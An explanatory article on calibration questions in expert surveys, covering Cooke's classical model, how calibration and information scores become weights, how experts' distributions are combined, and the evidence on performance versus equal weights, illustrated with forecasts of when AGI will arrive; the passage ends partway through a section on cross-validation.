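# Calibration questions in expert surveys on technology timelines, and whether they improve the weight given to forecasters

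## What is a calibration question, and what can a survey do with one?

A calibration question, sometimes called a seed question, is a survey question whose answer the organisers already know, or will soon learn, and use to score respondents. Expert surveys deal mostly with questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans or when a technology will arrive, so the responses give no early sign of which experts deserve trust. Calibration questions can give some indication. Researchers have used them in volcanology, public health and ecology, and surveys about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) involve the same difficulty in judging experts.

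Suppose two widely published AI researchers answer the same survey. One gives even odds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do, will exist by 2031. The other gives even odds that it will exist by 2065. Both can defend their dates, and a reader of the survey has to decide how much to trust each researcher. Reputation is a poor guide. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, cite a review of six expert panels in which the experts' ratings of one another correlated with years of experience and publication records but not with performance.

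Gaps this wide are common. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, placed AGI before 2030 within the range of expert opinion, though it noted that many experts disagree and judged none of the forecasts especially reliable. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. About half of the variance in their forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

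The eighth round of that panel, in April and May 2026, included both kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who were chosen for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. One item was a target question, the kind a survey is meant to answer and whose answer nobody yet knows. It asked in what year most panellists would come to agree that AGI exists, assuming they do so before 2100. The median expert answered 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Another item has the form of a calibration question. Panellists forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that any AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 on a benchmark run by the evaluation group METR. The median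 expert said 3.4 hours. The institute asked this because the forecast itself was of interest, but anyone can score it in January 2027, while it may be decades before anyone can score the AGI answers.

A calibration question only works if respondents cannot look up the answer. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for one model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, so the last panellists to reply could have had a strong hint that the others didn't. The question should also come from the experts' own field. Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes in which nine experts answered 13 calibration questions about 2006, such as the weight of fish that commercial boats had landed, before government agencies had released the figures. The 41 target questions concerned the same quantities in 2025, and in an imagined world where ships had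 never brought foreign species into the lakes. Those calibration questions were much more closely related to their targets than a benchmark result is to the arrival of AGI.

### Calibration and overconfidence

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person gives to statements match how often those statements prove true. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 80% of the statements they give an 80% probability will prove true. A single forecast cannot show whether someone is calibrated. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) point out in *Calibration of Probabilities* that one false statement does not discredit a forecaster who gave it 70%, but that something is plainly wrong if only 25 of 10,000 independent statements given 70% prove true.

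For numerical questions, experts usually state a range. With a 90% range, the expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above, so over many questions the ranges should contain the truth nine times in ten. A perfectly calibrated expert who gives ten such ranges should expect one miss but may have more by chance. Colson and Cooke calculate a 7% chance of three or more misses, a 1% chance of four or more, and a 0.2% chance of five or more. Roger Cooke's method for scoring experts, the classical model, uses a probability of this kind as the expert's score. Cooke calls it statistical accuracy, because "calibration" might suggest that analysts adjust the experts' answers as they would adjust an instrument.

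The usual fault is overconfidence, meaning that people give ranges too narrow, or probabilities too extreme, for what they know. In studies reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues, between 20% and 50% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, report that people's 90% ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. Many of these results come from trivia questions, but professionals do little better on their own subjects. Moore, in *When Less Confidence Leads to Better Results*, describes a survey in which American finance chiefs gave 80% ranges for stock-market returns, and the actual return fell within them less than a third of the time. A study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968, summarised in The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), found that forecasters were 53% confident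 on average but right only 23% of the time.

Some experts, however, are well calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues show that American weather forecasters' stated chances of rain in the period just ahead differed from the observed frequencies by only three percentage points on average. Experienced bridge players and racetrack bettors also do well, according to Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. All three groups get prompt feedback, whereas people who forecast AGI get none on the date itself. Experts can also be underconfident, as earlier work by Mandel found in more than 2,000 real forecasts by intelligence analysts.

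### Why calibration is not enough

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. If it rains on 40% of days in a town, a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain every morning will be perfectly calibrated over a year, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

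The Brier score, which dates from 1950, measures both. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. (Some versions add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.) Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is smallest when f equals p.

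In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Computing the parts starts with grouping the questions to which a forecaster gave the same probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination, which Murphy called resolution, is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, meaning the share of all events that happened. Both averages weight each group by its number of questions. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus that share, so it depends only on the events. In an invented example, three forecasters answer the same twenty questions, and eight of the events happen.

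| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 40% on all twenty (8 true) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Careful | 80% on ten (7 true), 10% on ten (1 true) | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.155 |
| Overconfident | 100% on the first ten, 0% on the other ten | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The base-rate forecaster has the best calibration but the worst score. The overconfident forecaster scores better despite having by far the worst calibration, because they sorted the questions as well as the careful forecaster did. Someone who knew the overconfident forecaster's record could read "certain" as 70% and "impossible" as 10%, which would lower the score to 0.15. This kind of correction can't improve the base-rate forecaster's score, because their answers are already calibrated.

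The uncertainty column matters when people answer different questions. On a set where 95% of events happen, a forecaster who says 95% every time gets a Brier score of 0.0475 without any skill. Brier scores rank forecasters fairly only when they answered the same questions, or questions of similar difficulty.

Range answers need a different measure alongside calibration, and the classical model uses informativeness, which is how narrow an expert's ranges are compared with a wide reference range. If the question is what share of a population a hazard has reached, a range from 5% to 10% is far more informative than one from 3% to 90%. Unlike discrimination, informativeness doesn't depend on outcomes. An expert who is sure that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2032 scores as highly informative whether or not they are right, so the measure is useful only alongside calibration.

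### Four uses of a test

The most modest use of calibration questions is to check the panel. Organisers publish the experts' scores beside their forecasts, and readers can discount the forecasts accordingly. Even established specialists can score poorly. Colson and Cooke found that, in 33 studies of such specialists carried out between 2006 and March 2015, 87 experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, and 233 fell below it. Organisers can also score combined forecasts this way to compare methods of combining them.

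A survey can also use scores to invite or keep only people who have done well. Tournament organisers selected superforecasters this way on a large scale, but mainly by their scores on geopolitical questions, not on questions about AI.

Weighting keeps everyone's answers but counts some more than others. The usual alternative is equal weights, where each expert's forecast counts the same. Performance weights can come close to selection, because the classical model gives no weight to experts who score below a cutoff. In the Great Lakes study, only two of the nine experts received any weight. Compared with performance weights, equal weights gave nearly the same median estimates, but ranges that were on average 34% wider. So weighting may change how certain a survey's answer looks without much changing the answer. This comparison doesn't show whether weighting makes the answer more accurate,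 or whether a score on this year's questions has any bearing on forecasts for 2050.

Finally, organisers can use test questions for training. Experts answer a batch, see how often they were right at each level of confidence, and try again. Training usually relies on general-knowledge questions because they are plentiful and their answers are readily available. This training can improve calibration. In a 1958 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues recount, 14 people saw their own results after each session, and their calibration error fell by 48% on average over five sessions, while that of a control group rose. It is less clear how much the skill transfers to other tasks. *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) found that it transferred modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

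Recent results are also mixed. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students forecast college football, and less than half an hour of training made them modestly better calibrated and more accurate. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, ran two larger experiments, with 610 and 871 people, and saw no improvement from feedback.

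Kelly and Mandel's study gives reason for caution even when training appears to succeed. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts on the populations of large cities before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. Before the course, the analysts were overconfident when they gave 90% ranges and underconfident when they judged true-or-false statements. The course reduced the overconfidence but worsened the underconfidence, and analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. It seems to have made them less confident in general, which helps only people who start out overconfident. They also knew no more about cities afterwards, judging 80% of the statements correctly before the course and 76% after it.

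Training changes the answers experts give, whereas weighting changes how much each answer counts. The two researchers with dates of 2031 and 2065 might both give wider ranges after such a course, but it would not bring their central dates closer together or show which was the better guess. Training and weighting also need different questions. Trivia may be adequate for practice in putting numbers on doubt, but it is unsuitable for weighting because, as Colson and Cooke note, experts do no better than other people on almanac questions, and their scores on them do not predict their performance in their own field.

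### Origins

The practice of scoring stated confidence began in weather forecasting. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, attached a degree of certainty to each of 1,951 predictions. He reported that 98.5% of those he had marked "almost certain" came true, against 78.7% of those he had marked "doubtful". Psychologists took up the subject in the late 1950s, and by 1976 Lichtenstein and colleagues had a sizeable literature to review. The subject also came up in nuclear engineering. In a 1975 study the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission documented how it had gathered expert judgments and opened the process to scientific review. This exposed large differences between experts and raised the question of whom to believe. In 1988 Roger Cooke, Mendel and Thijs proposed scoring experts against known facts from their own field and using the scores to weight their judgments.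 Roger Cooke set out the full method, known as the classical model, in a 1991 book. In 2017 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended it for expert judgments used in estimating the social cost of carbon, which is the economic damage done by emitting a further tonne of carbon dioxide.

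## How are test answers turned into weights?

The classical model scores each expert on calibration and informativeness, multiplies the two scores, and weights the expert in proportion to the product. It then takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. An invented example with three experts and ten calibration questions can show every step.

For each question, an expert states three values called quantiles. The 5% and 95% quantiles are the ends of a 90% range, and the 50% quantile is the median, which the expert thinks the true value is equally likely to fall above or below. Some studies also ask for the 25% and 75% quantiles. The answers must be on a continuous scale, such as a date or an object's weight. Cooke also proposed a version for discrete outcomes, such as yes-or-no events, but Hanea and Nane (2021) note in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*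 that it has rarely been used and needs many more questions to give reliable scores.

### Scoring calibration

The three quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals. For a calibrated expert, 5% of true values should fall below the 5% quantile, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the 95% quantile, and 5% above that. The analyst counts how many true values fell in each interval.

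| | Below 5% quantile | 5% quantile to median | Median to 95% quantile | Above 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Expert C | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Expert A's 90% ranges missed one true value, Expert C's missed three and Expert B's missed six.

The model measures the gap between the observed and expected shares by relative entropy, which statisticians also call Kullback–Leibler divergence. If s1 to s4 are the observed shares and p1 to p4 are the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), then:

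I(s, p) = s1 ln(s1/p1) + s2 ln(s2/p2) + s3 ln(s3/p3) + s4 ln(s4/p4)

The result is zero if the shares match, and it grows as the difference between them increases. An empty interval adds zero to the sum. For Expert A, the sum is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45), which comes to 0.075. Expert B's relative entropy is 0.751 and Expert C's is 0.178.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will have some gap by chance, so the next step is to measure how surprising the gap is. If each true value falls into one of the four intervals with the expected probabilities, independently of the others, then with many questions 2N × I(s, p) follows a chi-square distribution, where N is the number of questions. The distribution has three degrees of freedom because the four shares must add up to one. The calibration score is the p-value of the expert's result under this distribution, which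 is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a gap at least as large by chance.

For Expert A, 2 × 10 × 0.075 is 1.5, which gives a calibration score of 0.68. Expert B's result is 15.0, for a score of about 0.002, and Expert C's is 3.6, for a score of 0.31.

An expert cannot score 1 on ten questions, because that would require missing half a question at each end. The best possible counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1, which score 0.83. Hanea and Nane point out that an expert needs at least 20 questions to reach a score of 1. Oddly, a cautious expert whose ranges contain all ten true values, with five on each side of the median, scores only 0.55, which is worse than the 0.83 for an expert who missed one value at each end.

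### Scoring informativeness

The information score measures how much an expert's distribution differs from one that spreads probability evenly over a wide reference range. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains the true value, if known, and every expert's quantiles, then usually extends it by 10% at each end. The expert's quantiles cut this reference range into four pieces. If r1 to r4 are the shares of the range that the pieces take up, the score for the question is:

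Information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r1) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r2) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r3) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r4)

The expert's overall score is the average across questions. When answers span several orders of magnitude, analysts usually do the same calculation on a logarithmic scale.

On a question about a percentage, with a reference range from 0 to 100, an expert who gives quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 gets an information score of 0.55. Quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, and quantiles of 45, 50 and 55 score 1.76, so each halving of the range adds about 0.6. The score also depends on how the probability is spread within the 90% range. In an example from Hanea and Nane, an expert who gives quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 scores about as well as one who gives 40, 50 and 60. The first expert's range is three times as wide, but 45% of the probability lies between 15 and 17.

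An expert's information score also depends on the rest of the panel. If another expert gives an extreme answer, the reference range widens and everyone else looks more informative. Analysts therefore cannot compare information scores between studies, though they can compare calibration scores after adjusting for the number of questions.

### Weights and the cut-off

Suppose Experts A, B and C have information scores of 1.0, 2.0 and 1.5. Their weights are then:

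| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 59% |
| B | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0.3% |
| C | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 41% |

Expert B is the most informative of the three but has almost no influence. Expert B would need an information score of nearly 380 to match Expert A's weight. Hanea and Nane found that information scores ranged from 0.25 to 3.81 among 322 experts in studies before 2006.

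Calibration dominates the weights because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. The information score depends on the logarithm of an expert's range, so even a large change in the range has a modest effect. The calibration score falls roughly exponentially as the gap between observed and expected shares grows. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix covering 49 studies since 2006, reports that the best and worst calibration scores in a panel generally differ by a factor of 10,000 or more. Cooke intended calibration to dominate, since narrow ranges that miss the truth are of little use. In practice, information mostly determines the relative weights of experts with similar calibration scores.

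With the model's cut-off for calibration included, the full formula is:

weight ∝ calibration × information if calibration ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

Here α is the cut-off. In the example, a cut-off of 0.05 would remove Expert B and leave the other two weights almost unchanged. A cut-off of 0.5 would give Expert A all the weight.

Cooke's theory requires a cut-off but does not specify where to set it. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke credits the statistician Simon French with the usual solution. The analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, builds the resulting mixed distribution, and scores it on the calibration questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then chooses the cut-off whose mixture has the highest product of calibration and information scores. Some practitioners don't do this. Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these studies, prefers a cut-off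 low enough to give everyone some weight. Cooke considers this inconsistent with the theory but says it has worked well.

Choosing the cut-off this way usually concentrates the weight on one or two people. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated panels of eight experts answering 20 calibration questions. With the optimised cut-off, the weights were about as concentrated as if 1.2 to 1.4 experts had shared them equally, and forecasts on new questions were little or no better than with equal weights. Without a cut-off, the weights were as spread out as if three or four experts had shared them, and the error was 16% to 19% lower than with equal weights. The experts were simulated, but the result suggests that the optimised cut-off can discard useful opinions because of small differences in test scores.

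Experts with zero weight still affect the result, because their answers help set the reference range. Hanea and Nane describe a study of ice sheets in which only two experts had any weight, yet removing one of the others lowered the mixture's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. The optimised mixture can also score worse than the best individual. In a defence study, three experts tied for the highest possible score on 13 questions, but their mixture scored worse than any of them alone.

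The weights so far are global, so each expert has the same weight on every question. The model also allows item weights, which use the expert's information score on the question instead of the average. Suppose that on one target question Expert A gives a wide range with an information score of 0.5, while Experts B and C give narrow ranges that score 2.0. Expert A's weight on that question falls from 59% to 35%, and Expert C's rises to 65%. Item weights let experts reduce their own influence on questions they know little about, but this only helps if they can tell which questions those are. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) cites anecdotal evidence that item weights work better when experts have had more training in stating probabilities.

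### How much luck there is in ten questions

Small changes in a few answers can greatly change the weights. If Expert A had set the 5% quantile slightly higher on one question, the true value could have fallen just below it instead of just above. Expert A's counts would then be 2, 3, 5 and 0, and the calibration score would drop from 0.68 to 0.24. The same change on a second question would lower the score to 0.04. Widening Expert B's range slightly at the low end on one question and at the high end on another could bring two misses inside and raise the score from 0.002 to 0.10.

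| Change in the answers | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.3% | 41% |
| Expert A has one more miss | 34% | 0.5% | 66% |
| Expert A has two more misses | 7% | 0.7% | 92% |
| Expert B has two fewer misses | 50% | 15% | 35% |

With two more misses, Expert A would also fall below a cut-off of 0.05 and lose all influence. This could happen if two of the ten quantiles were slightly different, even if Expert A knew just as much.

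A perfectly calibrated expert answering ten independent questions has a 66% chance of scoring at least as well as Expert C. An overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, with misses equally likely at either end, has a 34% chance. A score like Expert C's is therefore only weak evidence of whether an expert is calibrated or overconfident. Expert B's score is much stronger evidence, because a calibrated expert would hardly ever miss six questions out of ten.

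The chi-square formula is also inaccurate with so few questions. The exact probability that a calibrated expert would do at least as badly as Expert A, calculated from all the possible counts for ten questions, is 93%, not the formula's 68%. For Expert C, it is 36%, not 31%. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, accept that the approximation is poor for small numbers of questions, but argue that it can still pick out large differences between experts, which real panels usually contain. This is a reasonable argument for giving Expert B almost no weight, but it does not justify the precise split between Experts A and C.

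Of the 49 studies that Nane and Cooke examined, 21 used exactly ten calibration questions and none used more than 21. Cooke reports that removing one of ten questions and recalculating the weights often changes the calibration score of the weighted mixture of forecasts by a factor of two or three. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 questions if there are no more than 35 target questions and experts have at least a day.

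More questions help less if their answers depend on the same events. The formula treats each question as a separate test, but a single surprise can make an expert miss several related questions, such as those about one indicator in several countries. In Calleo's simulations, 3% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 with ten independent questions, compared with 14% with ten strongly related questions and 68% with a hundred such questions. Extra questions made the problem worse because the formula counted repeated evidence as new. For three real studies, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil and economic growth, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 calibration questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Those estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how the questions are related.

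Nane and Cooke found a similar pattern in a 2018 study in which 20 experts on ice sheets answered 16 calibration questions. They recorded where each true value fell within each expert's distribution. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in these positions, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. This suggests that the panel tended to be surprised in the same direction on the same questions. A different set of questions could therefore have changed many experts' scores at once. The experts may still have differed in skill, since an overconfident expert who misses equally often at both ends has the same average position as a calibrated one.

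### Incentives for honest answers

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. The Brier score is one example. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain that such rules encourage careful and honest forecasts. The classical model's score has a weaker property that Cooke calls asymptotically strictly proper, meaning that it rewards honesty in the long run, over many questions.

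In outline, Cooke's proof is about an expert who answers a growing number of independent questions. If the expert answers honestly, then as judged by their own beliefs, the calibration score behaves like a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. With a cut-off of α, its expected value approaches (1 − α²)/2, or about 0.5 when α is 0.05. If the expert instead states ranges narrower than their honest ones, the relative entropy settles above zero, so multiplying it by 2N produces an ever larger number. Eventually the calibration score is almost certain to fall below the cut-off, and the expected score approaches zero. A high information score can't make up for this if it has an upper limit.

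The proof does not establish how many questions are enough, and with ten, an expert can sometimes expect more weight by slightly overstating their confidence. Suppose the reference range is 0 to 100, and an expert's beliefs about each of ten percentages follow a bell curve with a median of 50 and a 90% range from 30 to 70. Honest answers have an expected calibration score of 0.44 and an information score of 0.55, so the expected product is 0.24. If the expert instead reports a 90% range from about 34 to 66, which they believe has only an 80% chance of containing the truth, the expected calibration score falls to 0.36, but the information score rises to 0.76 and the expected product to 0.27. The gain is smaller for experts whose honest ranges are narrower, and roughly disappears when their information score is about 1.

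The guarantee also applies only to the average of an expert's answers, not to each one. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights give experts a reason to be honest about every quantity. They need not. On a test of 20 questions, an expert who knows none of the answers could get a perfect calibration score by answering every question dishonestly. The expert gives three absurdly high quantiles on one question and three absurdly low ones on another. On the other 18, the expert gives an absurdly low 5% quantile and an absurdly high 95% quantile, and puts the median absurdly high nine times and absurdly low nine times. The numbers of true values in the four ranges separated by the quantiles are then 1, 9, 9 and 1, exactly as expected from a calibrated expert. An analyst would notice such answers, and professional experts who sign their names to a study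 have little reason to try this.

Given these weaknesses, an obvious alternative is to weight experts by a score such as the Brier score, which rewards honesty on every question. Nane and Cooke object that rewarding honesty is different from rewarding quality. In their example, two forecasters predict the chance of rain on 1,000 days, each using the same ten probabilities, from 5% to 95%, on 100 days each. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on only 1% of the days with forecasts below 50% and on 99% of the days with forecasts above 50%. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.17 (lower is better).

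Nane and Cooke treat this as a fault in the Brier score, but the second forecaster has far better discrimination. Whether that outweighs the poor calibration depends on whether the analyst may correct the probabilities. The classical model uses experts' distributions without correcting them, which is a good reason for it to put calibration first.

Cooke considered simply choosing whatever weights would make the mixture of experts' answers score best. He rejected this for the classical model because, on real data, those weights generally do not reflect how well individual experts performed. An expert with a good score could end up with little influence for no apparent reason, and others might skew their answers to get the result they wanted.

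### The p-value as a measure of quality

The classical model grades each expert with a p-value, which statisticians normally use to decide whether data are compatible with a hypothesis. Cooke and Nane say they use it only to measure how well the experts' probabilities agree with the data, not to accept or reject experts. But a p-value depends on both the size of an expert's errors and the amount of evidence about them, so it behaves strangely as a grade in some ways.

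The calibration score depends on the length of the test. If Expert C kept the same shares of true values in each interval, the score would fall from 0.31 over ten questions to 0.07 over 20 and 0.003 over 40. Expert A's score would fall only to 0.11 over 40 questions. It would then be about 43 times Expert C's, compared with about twice as high after ten questions, even though neither expert's pattern of errors had changed. Analysts can partly correct for this when they compare studies by calculating every score as if each expert had answered the same number of questions.

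A longer test makes it easier to tell good experts from bad ones, but it doesn't make the weights of equally good experts equal. With many independent questions, a perfectly calibrated expert's calibration score, which is a p-value, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such experts have the same information score and independent calibration scores, there is a 50% chance that luck alone will give one at least twice the other's weight, and adding more questions doesn't reduce that chance.

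The score also ignores how close the true value was to the expert's median. Hanea and Nane give an example of two experts with identical 90% ranges on ten questions, each of which missed two true values. The first expert has a calibration score of 0.83. The second gives the same medians except on four questions, where the median is exactly right, but scores only 0.39. This is because the model counts a true value equal to the median as part of the interval below it, which moves two true values from one side of the median to the other.

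Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts should not read much into differences between calibration scores above about 0.05, but the weights depend directly on those differences. If an analyst treated Experts A and C as equally well calibrated, their information scores alone would determine the weights. Expert C would get 60% and Expert A 40%, nearly the reverse of the classical model's weights.

A score above 0.05 does not prove good calibration either, because the test may have been too short to reveal the expert's errors. In *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022) reversed the usual assumption and treated an expert as badly calibrated unless the answers showed that the share of ranges containing the truth was within five percentage points of the stated confidence. In one study they examined, the best of 21 experts gave 90% ranges that contained 14 of 16 true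 values and still did not pass. Their test needed about 100 questions to be clearly more useful than simply comparing that share with the stated confidence, and few surveys could ask busy experts that many.

Low scores cause a different problem, because the weights depend only on how experts compare with one another. In the study of political violence that Calleo reanalysed, all 15 experts who answered every question had calibration scores below 0.001, yet the optimised weights gave one of them 98% of the influence. Analysts can shrink such differences by scoring everyone as if they had answered fewer questions. Hanea and Nane advise against this, and say the evidence suggests equal weights are a much better choice for such panels.

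Nane and Cooke proposed another calibration score that avoids the chi-square approximation. It uses the position of each true value within the expert's distribution and has an exact formula for any number of questions. But it can't distinguish an expert whose medians are always a little too high from one whose errors go equally in both directions. It also gives its best score to an underconfident expert whose medians are always right. Correcting the p-value does not necessarily improve the weights. In Calleo's simulations, scores that allowed for related questions were fairer to calibrated experts, but the forecasts that used them were no more accurate. The original score rated everyone too low, but it still gave the lowest weights to the experts who most deserved them.

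### Averaging distributions or quantiles

Once the weights are known, the classical model combines the experts by averaging their distributions. For any value x, the combined probability that the answer is below x is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities:

F(x) = w1F1(x) + w2F2(x) + … + wnFn(x)

Statisticians call this a linear pool. To get a full distribution from three quantiles, the model spreads each expert's probability evenly within each interval. Another method averages the quantiles themselves, so the combined median is the average of the experts' medians. Both methods can use equal weights or performance weights. *Forecast combinations* (2022) calls the linear pool vertical averaging and the other method horizontal averaging. The names refer to a graph of cumulative probability, where the linear pool averages the heights of the curves at each value and the other method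 averages the values at each height.

The difference matters most when experts disagree as widely as the two AI researchers with median dates of 2031 and 2065. The first two rows of the table give invented quantiles for each researcher. The next two rows combine those quantiles with equal weights, allowing dates from 2027 to 2107.

| | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 2028 | 2031 | 2040 |
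| Second researcher | 2040 | 2065 | 2100 |
| Average of distributions | 2028 | 2040 | 2097 |
| Average of quantiles | 2034 | 2048 | 2070 |

Averaging the distributions preserves both researchers' views and gives a 90% range of 69 years. Averaging the quantiles gives a compromise that matches neither view, with a 90% range of 36 years. The first researcher thinks there is a 65% chance of AGI before 2034, but averaging the quantiles reduces that chance to 5%. If the average of the distributions is right, there is a 57% chance that the date will fall outside the 90% range produced by averaging the quantiles.

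The choice also affects how much influence experts with little weight have. If the first researcher had 90% of the weight, averaging the distributions would give a median of 2032 and a 95% quantile of 2079. The second researcher would have little effect on the median, but the combined forecast would still allow for a long wait. Averaging the quantiles would give a slightly later median, 2034, but a much earlier 95% quantile, 2046.

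There are good arguments for averaging quantiles in other settings. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* shows that both methods give the same mean but averaging quantiles always gives a narrower distribution. The narrower forecast can be better if the experts are already calibrated. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) explains that averaging calibrated experts' distributions makes the forecast too wide, because it adds their disagreement to uncertainty that each of them has already allowed for. If the experts are overconfident, however, averaging their quantiles can preserve the overconfidence. The paper proposes a compromise between the two methods. Other methods average the distributions first and then adjust the result, and *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) classes these as non-linear pools.

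Averaging quantiles does badly in studies that used the classical model, where most experts are overconfident. Cooke (2023), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, compared the methods on the calibration questions from 49 of these studies. Equally weighted averages of quantiles had calibration scores below 0.05 in 28 studies. When Cooke averaged distributions instead, scores fell below 0.05 in only two studies with equal weights and three with performance weights. On this measure, averaging distributions instead of quantiles made far more difference than the choice of weights.

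## Do weights based on test scores beat equal weights?

Performance weights usually score better than equal weights, even on calibration questions that weren't used to set them. The advantage is modest and comes from narrower ranges, not better calibration. Equal weights score better in roughly 15% to 40% of studies, depending on how researchers divide the questions. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one collection of studies, which Roger Cooke and his colleagues built at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands.

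### The Delft panels

*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) brings together results from the 45 expert panels with which analysts had used the classical model by 2006. Clients commissioned the studies to help with real decisions. The 521 experts gave more than 67,000 probability distributions, almost three-quarters of them about nuclear safety, volcanoes or dams.

Researchers usually compare weights by the resulting forecast's combined score, which is its calibration score times its information score. On this measure, performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of the 45 panels. In 15 panels, performance weights gave one expert all the weight. Both methods produced poorly calibrated forecasts for a panel of four experts on the movement of radioactive material through soil, with calibration scores of about 0.0001. Cooke and Goossens could explain this only by the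 small number of experts and bad luck.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, repeated the comparison with 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015. Performance weights did better than equal weights in all but one, a four-person study of grants for child health insurance. On average, the combined score for performance weights was 3.4 times that for equal weights. (Averages of ratios in this section are geometric means, so ratios of 4 and 1/4 average to 1.) Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of these experts were statistically accurate, so equal weights gave most of the influence to people with poor scores.

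These wins prove little, because analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to score the result. If ten people each guess ten coin tosses, the best guesser will probably get seven or eight right. Giving that person all the weight would score well on those ten tosses, but would get only five right on average on the next ten. Analysts also usually choose the cut-off that gives the classical model's mixture its best score on those same questions, which favors the model further.

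### Holding questions back

The best test would be to wait for the answers to the target questions, but this is seldom possible. Cooke and Goossens describe one exception, a study of Dutch office rents. Five experts gave ranges for 16 published rent indices, which served as calibration questions, and for 15 rents that an investment firm would receive on its own properties. The actual rents became available a year later. Across all 31 questions, performance weights had a calibration score of 0.82, against 0.005 for equal weights, but the medians from equal weights were slightly closer to the true figures.

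Most researchers have had to use cross-validation instead. They use some of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test the combined forecasts. With ten questions, an analyst might set the weights with eight and test on the other two, then repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight and average the scores.

In 2008, Robert Clemen became the first to ask how the classical model performs on new questions, which he tested by holding back one question at a time. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of the 14 studies he examined, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the same method to more of the Delft studies. In 2008 they found that performance weights did significantly better across 28 studies, but in 2009 they found no significant difference across 40.

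Cooke (2013) replied in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that this test is biased against performance weights. Removing a question raises the scores of experts who answered it badly, so the weights shift towards those experts when they are tested on that question.

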